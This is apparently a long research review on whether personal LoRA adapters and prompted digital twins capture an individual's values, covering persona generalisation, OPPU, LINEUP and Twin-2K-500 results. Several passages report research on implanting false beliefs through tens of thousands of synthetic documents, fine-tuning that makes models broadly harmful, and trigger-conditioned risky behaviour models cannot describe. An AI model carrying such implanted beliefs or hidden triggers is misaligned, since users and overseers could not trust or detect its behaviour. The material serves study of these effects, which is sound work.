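Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The rates on any two subjects followed approximately the same line in different models:

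Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For example, if α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. Raising the medical rate to 98% would raise the repair rate to about 50%.

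Changing the adapter's rank barely affected the slope. Drake and Eberstadt found a much broader change at rank 1 than at rank 64, but only in a model with 32 billion weights, larger than any Mukherjee and colleagues tested. The position of the trained layers mattered more. On one pair of subjects, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for only the last three.

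How evenly a trained behaviour spread to other subjects also depended on the behaviour. When the researchers trained models to flatter users on legal questions, the models flattered them about as much on money, security and sport. Unsafe advice spread less evenly. Nobody has measured this spread for a priority like family over income, so we don't know whether it would spread as easily as flattery.

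A trained behaviour can also appear mainly under the prompt that accompanied it in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 opening instructions. They measured narrowness as the behaviour's rate under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. If a model mentioned goblins 90% of the time under its training instruction and 30% of the time under others, its narrowness would be 60 percentage points.

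Behaviour spread furthest when the training instruction produced a character close to the model's default, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. The further the character was from the default, the more the behaviour tended to be confined to that instruction. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model, so distance from the default explained roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama.

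Zhao and colleagues then trained the model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default, before teaching it anything new. The narrowness of the flattery it later learned under that instruction fell from 26 points to 5.6, while the narrowness for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

A developer who trains the pharmacist's adapter only on prompts like "Reply to this text from your manager" may therefore get an adapter that refuses only when given that kind of prompt. The adapter would have learned a habit, even if the pharmacist refused because of a value. Varying the prompts might help the refusals spread to other prompts, but Zhao and colleagues tested only whether behaviour spread to new instructions. They did not test whether a priority learned from one kind of decision affected another kind.

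### A type of person or this person?

Selecting a character also brings in traits that the training data never contained. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. In related work from late 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on biographical facts about a well-known historical figure. The facts were individually harmless, but together they led the model to adopt his whole persona.

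This could be very useful for a digital twin, because training on a few facts about someone might also lead the model to reproduce many others, including how they would react to things they had never written about. But the base model's training data already included a great deal about that historical figure. It might include enough about Gwern for a similar result. It includes nothing about the pharmacist, so training on facts about her can only make the model imitate somebody like her.

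Suppose that, in the base model, 70% of women who refuse nine shifts in ten put their children first, 20% dislike the job and 10% have trouble getting home. All three types are equally likely to send the pharmacist's forty replies, so the formula for selecting a type gives the same percentages after training. The most probable type is still a mother who puts her children first, whether or not that describes the pharmacist.

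The devoted mother persona might also include opinions on schools, religion and money that the pharmacist doesn't share. Digital twins made by prompting sometimes drift towards demographic stereotypes. An adapter could make this harder to notice, because it would express the stereotype in her own writing style.

Training can select the right character only if the data includes choices on which similar people differ. Even then, the adapter may have to combine parts of several characters, because the base model may not contain one with the target person's mix of priorities.

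### When training fails to connect the facts

Fine-tuned models are often surprisingly bad at using what they were taught. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about invented people and things. In one test, the training text named a fictional celebrity and then described them. When the researchers later gave the model the description and asked for the name, its accuracy was near zero. When they put the training text in the prompt instead, the model got nearly every answer right.

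Prompting also beat fine-tuning on made-up comparisons, but by a smaller margin. For instance, after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting beat fine-tuning again on simple deductions that combined two facts.

In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, fine-tuning beat prompting, but the comparison used GPT-3.5, with at most 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The tasks also differed. GPT-3.5 was trained on thousands of distances that all pointed to Paris, a city it already knew, whereas Gemini had learned nothing about glon in pretraining. So fine-tuning seems to work better for finding a familiar concept that explains many examples than for working out what follows from a new fact.

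A liking for risk and devotion to one's children are familiar concepts, but how the pharmacist weighs her children against her mother, her debts and her colleagues is more like a set of new facts. If she once wrote that she left her old hospital because she never saw her daughters, a human reader would expect her to refuse a job with a long commute. An adapter trained on that sentence might not make the connection.

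Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model write rephrasings of the training text and inferences from it, then training on those as well. This is close to Gwern's plan for enriching the data. For a digital twin, however, the model writing the inferences would also have to guess the person's reasons. If it assumed she left for her children when she left because of a quarrel, the adapter would learn the mistake.

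With enough text, an adapter can learn a claim quite deeply. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained LoRA adapters on 40,000 varied documents, all written by a language model to support one false claim. After training on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model applied it in related tasks. Models usually kept such beliefs through several rounds of argument, unless the beliefs contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well. Few people express a belief in that many different ways, and the pharmacist's refusals are almost paraphrases of each other.

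In the same experiments, Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was false, and in some cases explained which parts were wrong. These additions weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. The model could recognise that the documents were false when asked, but it still learned the claims from training on them. Since 2026, researchers have used the term "negation neglect" for this kind of failure, where a model learns a claim from text that denies it.

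Personal writing often includes claims the writer rejects. The pharmacist might text her sister "he thinks I'd do anything for double pay" or "oh yes I LOVE working Saturdays". A political writer may quote opponents at length to disagree with them. Slocum and colleagues tested factual claims, so we don't know how often an adapter would take on attitudes that a person was mocking. But the claims their models learned despite the warnings were plausible ones, so an adapter might also learn a plausible attitude such as wanting double pay.

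One change did prevent the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claims were true, and the belief was gone when they removed the instruction. They think the training changed a role the model was playing without changing its usual character. An adapter trained under the instruction "pretend to be this woman" might likewise learn a role that disappears when the instruction is removed.

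### Why a real person's record is harder to learn

Betley and colleagues' gamblers always took the risk. People are less obliging, and this makes a large difference to what training rewards. Suppose a model starts by giving each of two options a probability of 0.5. If it learns only how often a person chooses one of them, its average loss falls by:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of choices that go the same way.

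| Record | Bits saved per choice by learning one overall tendency |
|---|---|
| Takes the risk every time | 1.00 |
| Takes the risk 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Takes the risk 60% of the time | 0.03 |

If a model starts out giving both choices equal probability, learning a general liking for risk reduces its training loss about one thirty-fourth as much for a person who takes the risk 60% of the time as for one who always takes it. A more specific pattern in the person's choices can easily reduce the loss more.

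The pharmacist might refuse 95% of her manager's requests but accept 80% of requests from colleagues in trouble. If she gets equal numbers of each, she refuses 57.5% overall. Learning that she tends to refuse saves about 0.02 bits per choice, while learning the separate rates saves about 0.50. Training would strongly favour the conditional pattern, the kind Mischel and Shoda thought was most characteristic of people. But it wouldn't show why she behaves this way. She may value loyalty to her colleagues or just dislike her manager.

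Models can learn a pattern of behaviour without being able to describe it. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did worse than the original model on questions about whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had earlier got better results with this test, so models don't always fail it.

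*Connecting the Dots* found a similar problem when the training examples came from two rules. In one version, some examples subtracted 1 from a number and others multiplied it by 3, with no label showing which rule applied. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the examples almost perfectly, but it did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two rules from a list. Someone who follows different priorities at work and at home without naming them presents much the same difficulty, with many more than two rules.

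Mixed data can also prevent a broad change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before the model became broadly harmful, and that a small amount of later training on good examples largely reversed the effect. This threshold may not apply to values, but it suggests that a few hundred unusual choices could have little effect when mixed with thousands of ordinary messages.

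Artificial data also appear to produce general dispositions more reliably than human writing does, though researchers don't yet fully understand why. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features they had found, and turned up stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models broadly harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing must have helped. Betley and colleagues describe another study in which incorrect answers written by people did produce broadly harmful behaviour, but mostly in models that had also become incoherent.

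The pharmacist wrote her messages herself, and few of them answer clear questions. A developer could have a language model turn them into questions and answers, which might make a general disposition easier to learn. But the model would then choose which of her priorities each message illustrated, and where she hadn't said, it would probably choose the one most people in her position would have.

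## How well do models of one person predict decisions they have not seen?

Researchers test a digital twin by holding back some of a person's decisions and checking whether the model can predict them. How much this shows depends on how similar those decisions are to the ones the model has already seen. Suppose a pharmacist's twin has learned from her replies to forty texts about evening shifts. It could predict her reply to another one just by repeating her usual answer, but it has no usual answer to repeat when asked whether she would move her mother into a care home. Researchers have mostly tested personal adapters on familiar decisions like the one about the shift. Most of the evidence on less familiar decisions comes from prompted models.

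### One adapter per user

OPPU, short for One PEFT Per User, gives each user of a language model a personal adapter. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, train in two stages:

1. They train one LoRA adapter on many other users, so that the model learns the task, and merge it into the base model.
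2. They freeze the merged model and train a new adapter for each user on that user's history alone.

The personal adapter then only has to learn how this user differs from other people doing the same task.

They tested OPPU on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, using the 100 users with the longest histories. The seven tasks included predicting which tag a user gave a film, how many stars they gave a product and what title they gave a scientific paper. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, later reran OPPU and compared it with other methods, including their own, LINEUP. All results below use Llama-2-7B as the base model and are averages of three runs.

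| Method | Film tags: accuracy | Star ratings: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 3.2% | 1.342 stars |
| Trained on other users only | 47.0% | 0.221 stars |
| The same, plus retrieval from the user's history | 55.2% | 0.216 stars |
| The same, plus a personal adapter (OPPU) | 61.9% | 0.181 stars |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 0.152 stars |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's data, which taught the model how to do the task. The personal adapters also raised accuracy on film tags by about 15 percentage points.

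It's less clear that personal adapters beat retrieval. In the original experiments, the adapters alone scored 60.0% on film tags, while retrieving four items from the user's history scored 62.2%. So showing the model a few of someone's past tags worked about as well as training an adapter on all of them. Using both scored 64.5%.

The results for star ratings are based on little data. The original test had only 112 ratings. Tan, Zeng and colleagues report error figures that imply the model trained only on other users got 24 wrong, while the personal adapters got 19 wrong. That five-rating improvement is encouraging, but it could easily be larger or smaller with another set of users.

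LINEUP's results also suggest that an adapter may not need to store much about each user. Sui and colleagues trained a bank of 32 components on other users' data. For each new user, LINEUP selects components using the user's history and the question, then tunes eight numbers on that history, compared with 4.19 million in an OPPU adapter. Even without tuning those eight numbers, LINEUP scored 63.9% on film tags, slightly more than OPPU, probably because users' adapters have a lot in common.

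### What film tags and star ratings measure

Two people with the same values can tag a film differently. One might choose "based on a book" and the other "thought-provoking", because they use tags for different purposes. An adapter that learns which tags someone prefers has learned a habit, and perhaps something about their taste in films. It could predict all of the pharmacist's tags without learning anything about how she weighs her children against her income.

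The rating task has even less to do with values. The model reads a user's review and predicts how many stars the user gave. If the review says the kettle broke after a week, the rating is easy to guess. Beyond what the review says, the rating depends mostly on how generous the user is, such as whether they give three stars or four to a product that "does the job". This explains how a model given only the review could predict 88 of the 112 ratings exactly.

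Tan, Zeng and colleagues also made some tasks harder by keeping only the 100 items in each user's history least similar to the question. The personal adapters kept part of their advantage. Their rating predictions were off by a total of 22 stars, compared with 20 with the full history and 25 for the model trained only on other users. In writing paper titles, they kept about 40% of their advantage, measured by how many words the generated titles shared with the real ones. Some of this loss may be due to having less data, since the full histories were several times longer.

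This is some evidence that an adapter can learn a pattern that applies beyond near-copies of its training examples. But even the least similar items in a person's review history are still product reviews. This is like training on the pharmacist's replies about weekday shifts and testing on weekend shifts, when it would be more interesting to predict what she would do about a job offer.

*PEFT-U* (2024), another benchmark for fine-tuning on individual users, focuses on cases where the same input needs different outputs for different people. This is useful for testing values, because a model that ignores the user can't be right about everyone. But the benchmark represents each user's perspective only by the outputs they prefer, so it can't distinguish two people who prefer the same output for different reasons.

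A better test would be to train an adapter on one person's choices between their priorities, then check whether it predicts how they choose between the same priorities in a different part of life. The OPPU and LINEUP experiments did not include this test.

### What 500 answers add to a prompt

The largest test of digital twins on unfamiliar questions used prompting. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news story, how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants and whether they supported redistributing income. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and had it answer the new ones as that person.

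Their accuracy measure gave partial credit for near misses, as Toubia and colleagues' had. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
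| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full twins beat random answers by 11.9 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 achieved 10.5 of those points with no information about the person. Age, income, religion, politics and ten other demographic facts added 1.2 points. The hundreds of other answers, which covered personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

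The correlations are a little more encouraging. The additional answers raised the average from about 0.15 to 0.20, so they evidently contained some information about how people with similar backgrounds differ, but not much. By the formula used earlier for Facebook posts, predictions that correlate at 0.20 with people's answers can be at most about 2% closer to them than guessing the average answer for everyone.

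Some questions differed greatly from these averages. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the earlier answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56. Accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%, because the twins ranked people better but still often missed their exact answers. So a prompted twin can be quite informative when someone's earlier answers are directly relevant to the new question.

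### Stereotypes and good intentions

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins stayed too close to the base model's default answers. On average, a full twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from the person's answer, 17.5% away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, and 13% away from the answer based on demographics alone.

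Low variation in predictions isn't always a fault. If a predictor correlates with people's answers at 0.20, its most accurate predictions will vary a fifth as much as the answers do, because predictions should stay near the average when there is little information to use. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows only the month should predict a typical temperature every day. Low variation is a problem when a twin is used to speak for someone, because a series of cautious guesses can portray a person with no unusual opinions.

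A study about hidden fees provides more direct evidence of stereotyping. Conservatives were less likely than liberals to want the government to regulate fees, and the twins reproduced this difference but exaggerated it by overstating liberals' support for regulation. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

For anyone interested in values, the most worrying errors all went in the same direction. Compared with the real participants' answers, the twins' answers showed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer would make the person look good. The St Petersburg researchers similarly found that models rated people as too kind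 and honest.

The twins also sometimes repeated findings from psychology textbooks. In a well-known experiment on organ donation, many more people agree to donate when they are enrolled by default and have to opt out. The twins showed this effect strongly, but the participants in the new study didn't show it. When the choice was about a green energy plan instead, the participants tended to stay with whichever plan they started on, but the twins didn't. A twin can therefore do well on a famous experiment by giving the published result, without using anything it learned about the person.

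### Is the information there at all?

The weak results might be due to the language model, or the 500 answers might contain little information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues investigated this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method for tables of data. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' earlier answers and their actual answers to the new question, then had it predict the other participants' answers to that question.

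This gave XGBoost a big advantage, because the twins had no access to anyone's answers to the new questions. Even when trained on 650 people, XGBoost had an average correlation below 0.29. The twins did about as well on correlation as XGBoost trained on 180 people, and about as well on accuracy as XGBoost trained on 75.

So most of the problem seems to be the data. Someone's answers to a few hundred general questions don't determine whether they will share a particular headline, or at least neither method could find how. The figure of 0.29 is also close to the upper end of the correlations that van den Berg and colleagues found between moral values and specific acts. Perhaps nobody, including the participants' friends, could predict these choices much better from general questions.

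A personal adapter trained on the same 500 answers would face the same limit. It could do better only if training used the information better than prompting did, or if the adapter was trained on other data, such as years of messages.

### Fine-tuning on many people

Peng and colleagues built one version of their twins on a GPT-4.1 model they had fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. Another version used Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Neither beat the best prompted version, ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which had an average correlation of 0.23 and an accuracy of 75.2%. Centaur did worse than GPT, perhaps because it builds on an older Llama model or because the new questions were in an unfamiliar format.

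In the paper introducing Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned model scored lower on held-out questions than their prompted twins did (69.61% versus 71.72%).

All of the models in these experiments were trained on many people. Such training teaches a model how people in general answer questions, roughly as the first stage of OPPU does, and the model still has to get its information about the individual from the prompt. None of the experiments tested an equivalent of OPPU's second stage, which gives each person their own adapter, so these results don't count against personal adapters.

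The new answers are public and can be matched to the original data, so researchers could train an adapter on each person's 500 answers and test it on the 164 new outcomes. The demographics-only twins would be a demanding comparison.

### New topics and changes of mind

If a model has captured a person's values, learning their views on one subject should help it predict their views on another. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompted models. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where), and gave the models two tasks.

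The model had two tasks. The first was to infer what the person currently believed. For example, given part of an interview, it had to infer whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to surveillance cameras. The second was to predict how the person would respond to a change in the situation, such as how they would feel about cameras, on a scale from 1 to 10, if the police kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. A prediction within two points of the person's answer counted as correct.

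The best systems scored 77.6% on current beliefs and 68.6% on the changed situations. Always giving the most common answer scored 65.8% and 58.2%. When 13 of the participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 85% and 86% of the time. The best systems closed about 62% of the gap between the most-common-answer score and participants' own consistency on current beliefs, but only 38% on changed situations.

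The more revealing results come from changing what the model reads about the person. Li and colleagues report these figures for GPT-4o:

| Information in the prompt | Current beliefs | Changed situations |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's answers on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |

Someone's own words on a topic helped a great deal in predicting their views on it. GPT-4o's accuracy on changed situations fell to 39.3% when the researchers gave it another person's answers on the topic, so it was also using information about the individual. But a person's views on surveillance or healthcare were almost useless for predicting their current beliefs about zoning, and only slightly useful for predicting how those beliefs would change.

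In one case, a Qwen model's accuracy at predicting how people would respond to zoning changes fell from 62.3% to 24.8% when it used their answers about surveillance. Random guessing averaged 43.1% across the three topics, so the model must have drawn the wrong conclusions from those answers.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match new questions to similar passages in the interview instead of reasoning from a consistent picture of the person. That fits the results, but people may not be very consistent across these topics either. A woman who dislikes cameras because she values privacy might have no strong view on blocks of flats, or might oppose them because she values quiet. It would be useful to have people who know the participants well make the same predictions. If a husband could use his wife's views on healthcare to predict her views on zoning, the models would clearly be missing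 a connection between the two.

The models also tended to predict that people would not change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted whether a person's opinion would change with only 49% accuracy, but it predicted the direction of a change with 89% accuracy. Longer interviews made almost no difference to predictions about changed situations. This would be a serious weakness in a guardian angel. The pharmacist's twin might keep turning down evening shifts after her daughters had left home, even if it had a record of her saying that they were her only reason for doing so.

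### Choices about medical treatment

Whether to accept a painful treatment for a chance of living longer depends heavily on the patient's values. Relatives often have to decide when the patient can't, which has led to proposals for a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. The journal article *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the proposal as fine-tuning a language model on a patient's digital footprint to simulate which treatment the patient would choose.

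The article argues that such a system would be either unnecessary or no help. If the pharmacist once texted her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her sister can show the doctor the message. Without such a message, a model trained on her texts about shifts and swimming lessons has to guess. The model would be most useful when many small remarks together suggest what she would want and no relative has read them all. Researchers would need to test whether a model can combine such remarks correctly.

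A prompted model has had some success with a simpler version of the problem. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between two treatments with 70.5% accuracy after seeing examples of a patient's earlier choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

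But the patients were probably synthetic. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a conference poster that appears to describe the same work, reports that the researchers derived 50 synthetic patients from the choices of real people with cancer. Synthetic patients may follow their preferences more consistently than a frightened person in hospital would. GPT-4 also did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. Most patients would often agree on those choices, so predicting them correctly may require little knowledge of the individual.

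The examples and the test questions also came from the same questionnaire, which described each treatment by the same features. The task was to learn how much weight a patient gave to each feature, such as long-term survival, and apply those weights to new combinations. This is closer to measuring a value than predicting film tags is, but it doesn't show whether the weights would stay the same in another setting.

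There is some reason to doubt that a model of one person would predict unseen decisions well, because people's preferences can change with the details of a situation. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people made 75 decisions about their future care, including whether to accept resuscitation, with the help of a prompted GPT-4o agent. They said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of the decisions, and nine people revised their initial preferences as they moved between scenarios. One scenario involved a long period of dependency leading to a nursing home, with worries about cost and the burden on others. Someone who generally wants every possible treatment may feel differently when they imagine their daughter paying for it.

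An adapter trained on these people's initial statements would have learned preferences that many of them gave up within the session. The *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project at NUS Medicine, part of the National University of Singapore, tries to account for such changes by learning from a patient's responses to a series of scenarios. It aims to record how the importance a patient places on longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others changes with the situation, much like Mischel and Shoda's if–then patterns.

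### Why some twins look much better

Other researchers have reported much better results than Peng and colleagues did. The best known come from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who made twins of 1,052 Americans by putting transcripts of two-hour interviews into a model's prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the twins predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 83% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. The figure was 66% for economic games, in which people decide how to divide money or whether to trust a stranger.

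Kinzinger and Hartmann made prompted twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey that records more than 900 answers per person in a single year. On held-back questions, the twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best average correlation was 0.59. With a correlation of 0.59, predictions can be about 19% closer to people's answers than guessing the average, compared with 2% for a correlation of 0.20.

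This difference probably arises because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt. Household surveys contain many overlapping questions about work, family, spending and time use. If a woman has reported that she works 20 hours a week and has two children under ten, her other answers about work and childcare are easy to guess. Participants in the American mega-study answered questions that researchers had designed later for separate studies, often about topics the original survey did not cover.

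The results also depend on how the correlation is calculated. Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Suppose the pharmacist, like nearly everyone, rates honesty 5 out of 5, friendship 4 and fame 1. A model that gives everyone's typical answers will match her pattern across the three questions almost perfectly. But it will give her colleagues the same ratings, so its ratings can't show which of them cares more about honesty.

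The interview twins scored 83%, but twins based only on demographics scored 74% on the same survey. The interviews therefore added only nine points, though that is still far more than the 0.2 points that hundreds of survey answers added in the mega-study. Two hours of talking may contain more relevant information than a questionnaire does. Peng and colleagues suggest that the interviews may instead have covered the same subjects as the test questions. Other researchers can't check this because the interview data aren't public.

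The models built from interviews predicted people's choices in economic games less accurately than their attitudes or personality. The games are more interesting than the headline result because choosing how much money to give a stranger is a real decision between self-interest and generosity, and interviews rarely include anything like it.

### Have newer models helped?

GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, performed poorly, and later models don't seem to be much better at using the same information. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than GPT-4.1 at its best setting.

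Two studies from the second half of 2026 used GPT-5.4 models with Twin-2K-500 and kept the models' weights fixed. One of them, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), predicted whether people would buy particular products at particular prices, such as a box of 30 fruit juice pouches for $9.43. Given a person's whole survey history, the small model GPT-5.4-nano was right 57.3% of the time on one set of answers and 55.8% on another set that the same people gave later. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85% of the time.

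The researchers then had a language model look for the parts of the survey that mattered for these purchases. It proposed six influences, and the researchers kept the two that improved predictions for a first group of 20 people. These were how well a person restrained their spending and whether they disliked owning what everybody else owns. Together they drew on only seven of the survey questions.

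Given only seven relevant survey answers and a short rule for using them, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose to 62.3% for 30 new people and 62.6% for 20 new products. The larger GPT-5.4, given the full survey, did not consistently beat the small model. So selecting relevant answers helped more than using a stronger model on all of them, which supports Gwern's view that a few well-chosen questions are more useful than a large record. Even with this improvement, the small model was wrong about more than a third of ordinary shopping decisions.

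*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, November 2026) tested a more general approach. A model rewrote each person's survey as a three-part profile covering who the person is, how they make decisions and what they prefer. Across 17 tasks and 100 people, predictions from these profiles were more accurate than predictions from the raw survey by 1.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.2 with GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the gain was on the shopping questions, which made up a third of the score. When the researchers weighted each task equally, only the improvement with GPT-5.4-mini remained statistically significant.

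Models newer than GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026, may do better, since language models have improved quickly in other areas. But if the survey contains little information about how someone would choose, as the XGBoost results suggest, better data will probably help more than a better model.

The November study also came close to testing whether knowing someone's values improves predictions. Adding the part of the profile about preferences improved them, while the part about how people make decisions added little. The preferences part covered budgets, attitudes to risk, generosity and the prices a person would pay, so it unsurprisingly helped with shopping. The survey included a 24-question values questionnaire, but the researchers put its results in the background part, along with age, politics and personality. Every version of the profile included that part, so the effect of the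 values answers is unknown. Repeating the test without those 24 answers would measure it.

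## What do the weights of a personal adapter show?

A twin could predict many of the pharmacist's answers from her habits or from what most people would say. Examining the adapter's weights, and what they change inside the model, might show which of these the twin uses. Researchers have examined adapters trained on real people's data this way, but only for tasks such as tagging films. Those who looked for values used artificial training data or models without adapters.

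### What people's adapters have in common

To prepare for LINEUP, Sui and colleagues examined 350 personal adapters trained with OPPU's method on four tasks. Each adapter changed 64 of the model's matrices. Each matrix's output has 4,096 dimensions, but a rank-8 adapter can change it along only eight directions, so two people's adapters could easily have had no directions in common.

To check, the researchers took one group of users' adapters and found the 32 output directions that accounted for most of the changes to each matrix. They then measured how much of a new user's change, D, lay along those directions:

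coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

The columns of Q are the 32 directions, and ‖D‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in D. For example, if the change were an arrow (3, 4) and the only shared direction ran along the first axis, coverage would be 9/25, or 36%. Random directions, 32 of them, would cover about 32/4,096, or 0.78%, while the directions learned from other users covered between 54.1% and 67.9%.

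Much of this overlap has nothing to do with the individual users. Sui and colleagues also shuffled everyone's training examples into made-up users with the same amounts of data, trained an adapter for each, and learned 32 directions from those. They then measured how much of the real users' changes each set of directions covered:

| Task | Directions from real users | Directions from shuffled users |
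|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Categorising news | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Titling papers | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Rewording tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% |

The shuffled users had no consistent tastes, but their directions still gave two-thirds to four-fifths as much coverage. That part of the overlap presumably comes from the task and the training procedure. The other 14 to 21 percentage points depend on keeping each person's examples together, so they probably reflect real differences between people. For example, if some users prefer the tag "based on a book" and others prefer "thought-provoking", their adapters may push in opposite directions along the same line. In a shuffled adapter, those pushes would mostly cancel out.

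Between 32% and 46% of a typical adapter lay outside the shared directions. This part could be unique to the person or noise from training on limited data. Training two adapters on the same person from different random starting points would help show which, because noise should differ between them.

A large change to the weights can also have little effect on the answers, so Sui and colleagues measured how useful the shared directions were. For each question, they calculated how the probability of the right answer would change if a user's adapter were strengthened along each of eight directions. They then ranked the directions by this change and compared the rankings between questions.

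The rank correlation between two questions from the same user averaged 0.145 for film tags and 0.400 for news categories, compared with 0.008 and 0.059 for two questions from different users. So a direction that helped with one of a person's questions was somewhat more likely to help with their others. But 82.7% of the variation for film tags and 61.3% for news was between questions from the same user. This share would have been zero if the eight numbers had been the same for all of a user's questions.

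This variation is consistent with values, since a value should matter a lot for some questions and hardly at all for others, as should the if–then patterns that Mischel and Shoda described. But the agreement within each user isn't evidence of values. For example, a journalist who mostly covers politics will have similar articles to categorise, and similar articles will probably involve the same directions.

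Another of their tests gives better evidence that a person's history contains individual information. They calculated a small shift in the model's internal activity that would make a user's past answers more probable, then removed the part due to the average effect of each tag or category. The rest still made the same user's new answers more probable. Shifts calculated from another person's history didn't reliably help, even when that person had used a similar mix of tags. But the individual information could be a habit, such as tagging a film "dark comedy" when most people would choose "social commentary".

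### Eight numbers and 67 million

LINEUP fits only eight numbers to each user, but it beat private adapters with 4.19 million. It relies mostly on parts that all users share, so this result doesn't show that eight numbers are enough to describe a person. One shared part is a bank of 32 rank-4 adapters. To choose among them, LINEUP averages the model's numerical representations of the words in a user's history, scores the adapters with this average and keeps the best ones. It then adjusts the scores for each question and combines four adapters. The eight numbers only control a further correction, whose other parts are the same for everyone.

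The bank alone contains about 67 million numbers:

32 × 4 × 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 67,108,864

Sui and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributed to accuracy on film tags. Accuracy was 49.7% with components from a random part of the bank, little better than with no personalisation. Choosing components by the user's history alone raised it to 58.5%, and using both the history and the question raised it to 63.4%. The correction controlled by the eight numbers added the last 1.1 percentage points. The bank already contains common ways in which people's tagging differs, while a private adapter has to learn everything about a user's tagging from that user's history.

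LINEUP's choice of components is also unlikely to reflect values, because it relies on an average of word representations, which ignores word order. "I put family before money" and "I put money before family" give the same average. The average can still show that someone writes about money and family, or uses certain words a lot. The eight fitted numbers could in principle capture more, because LINEUP fits them using the full text of the user's examples.

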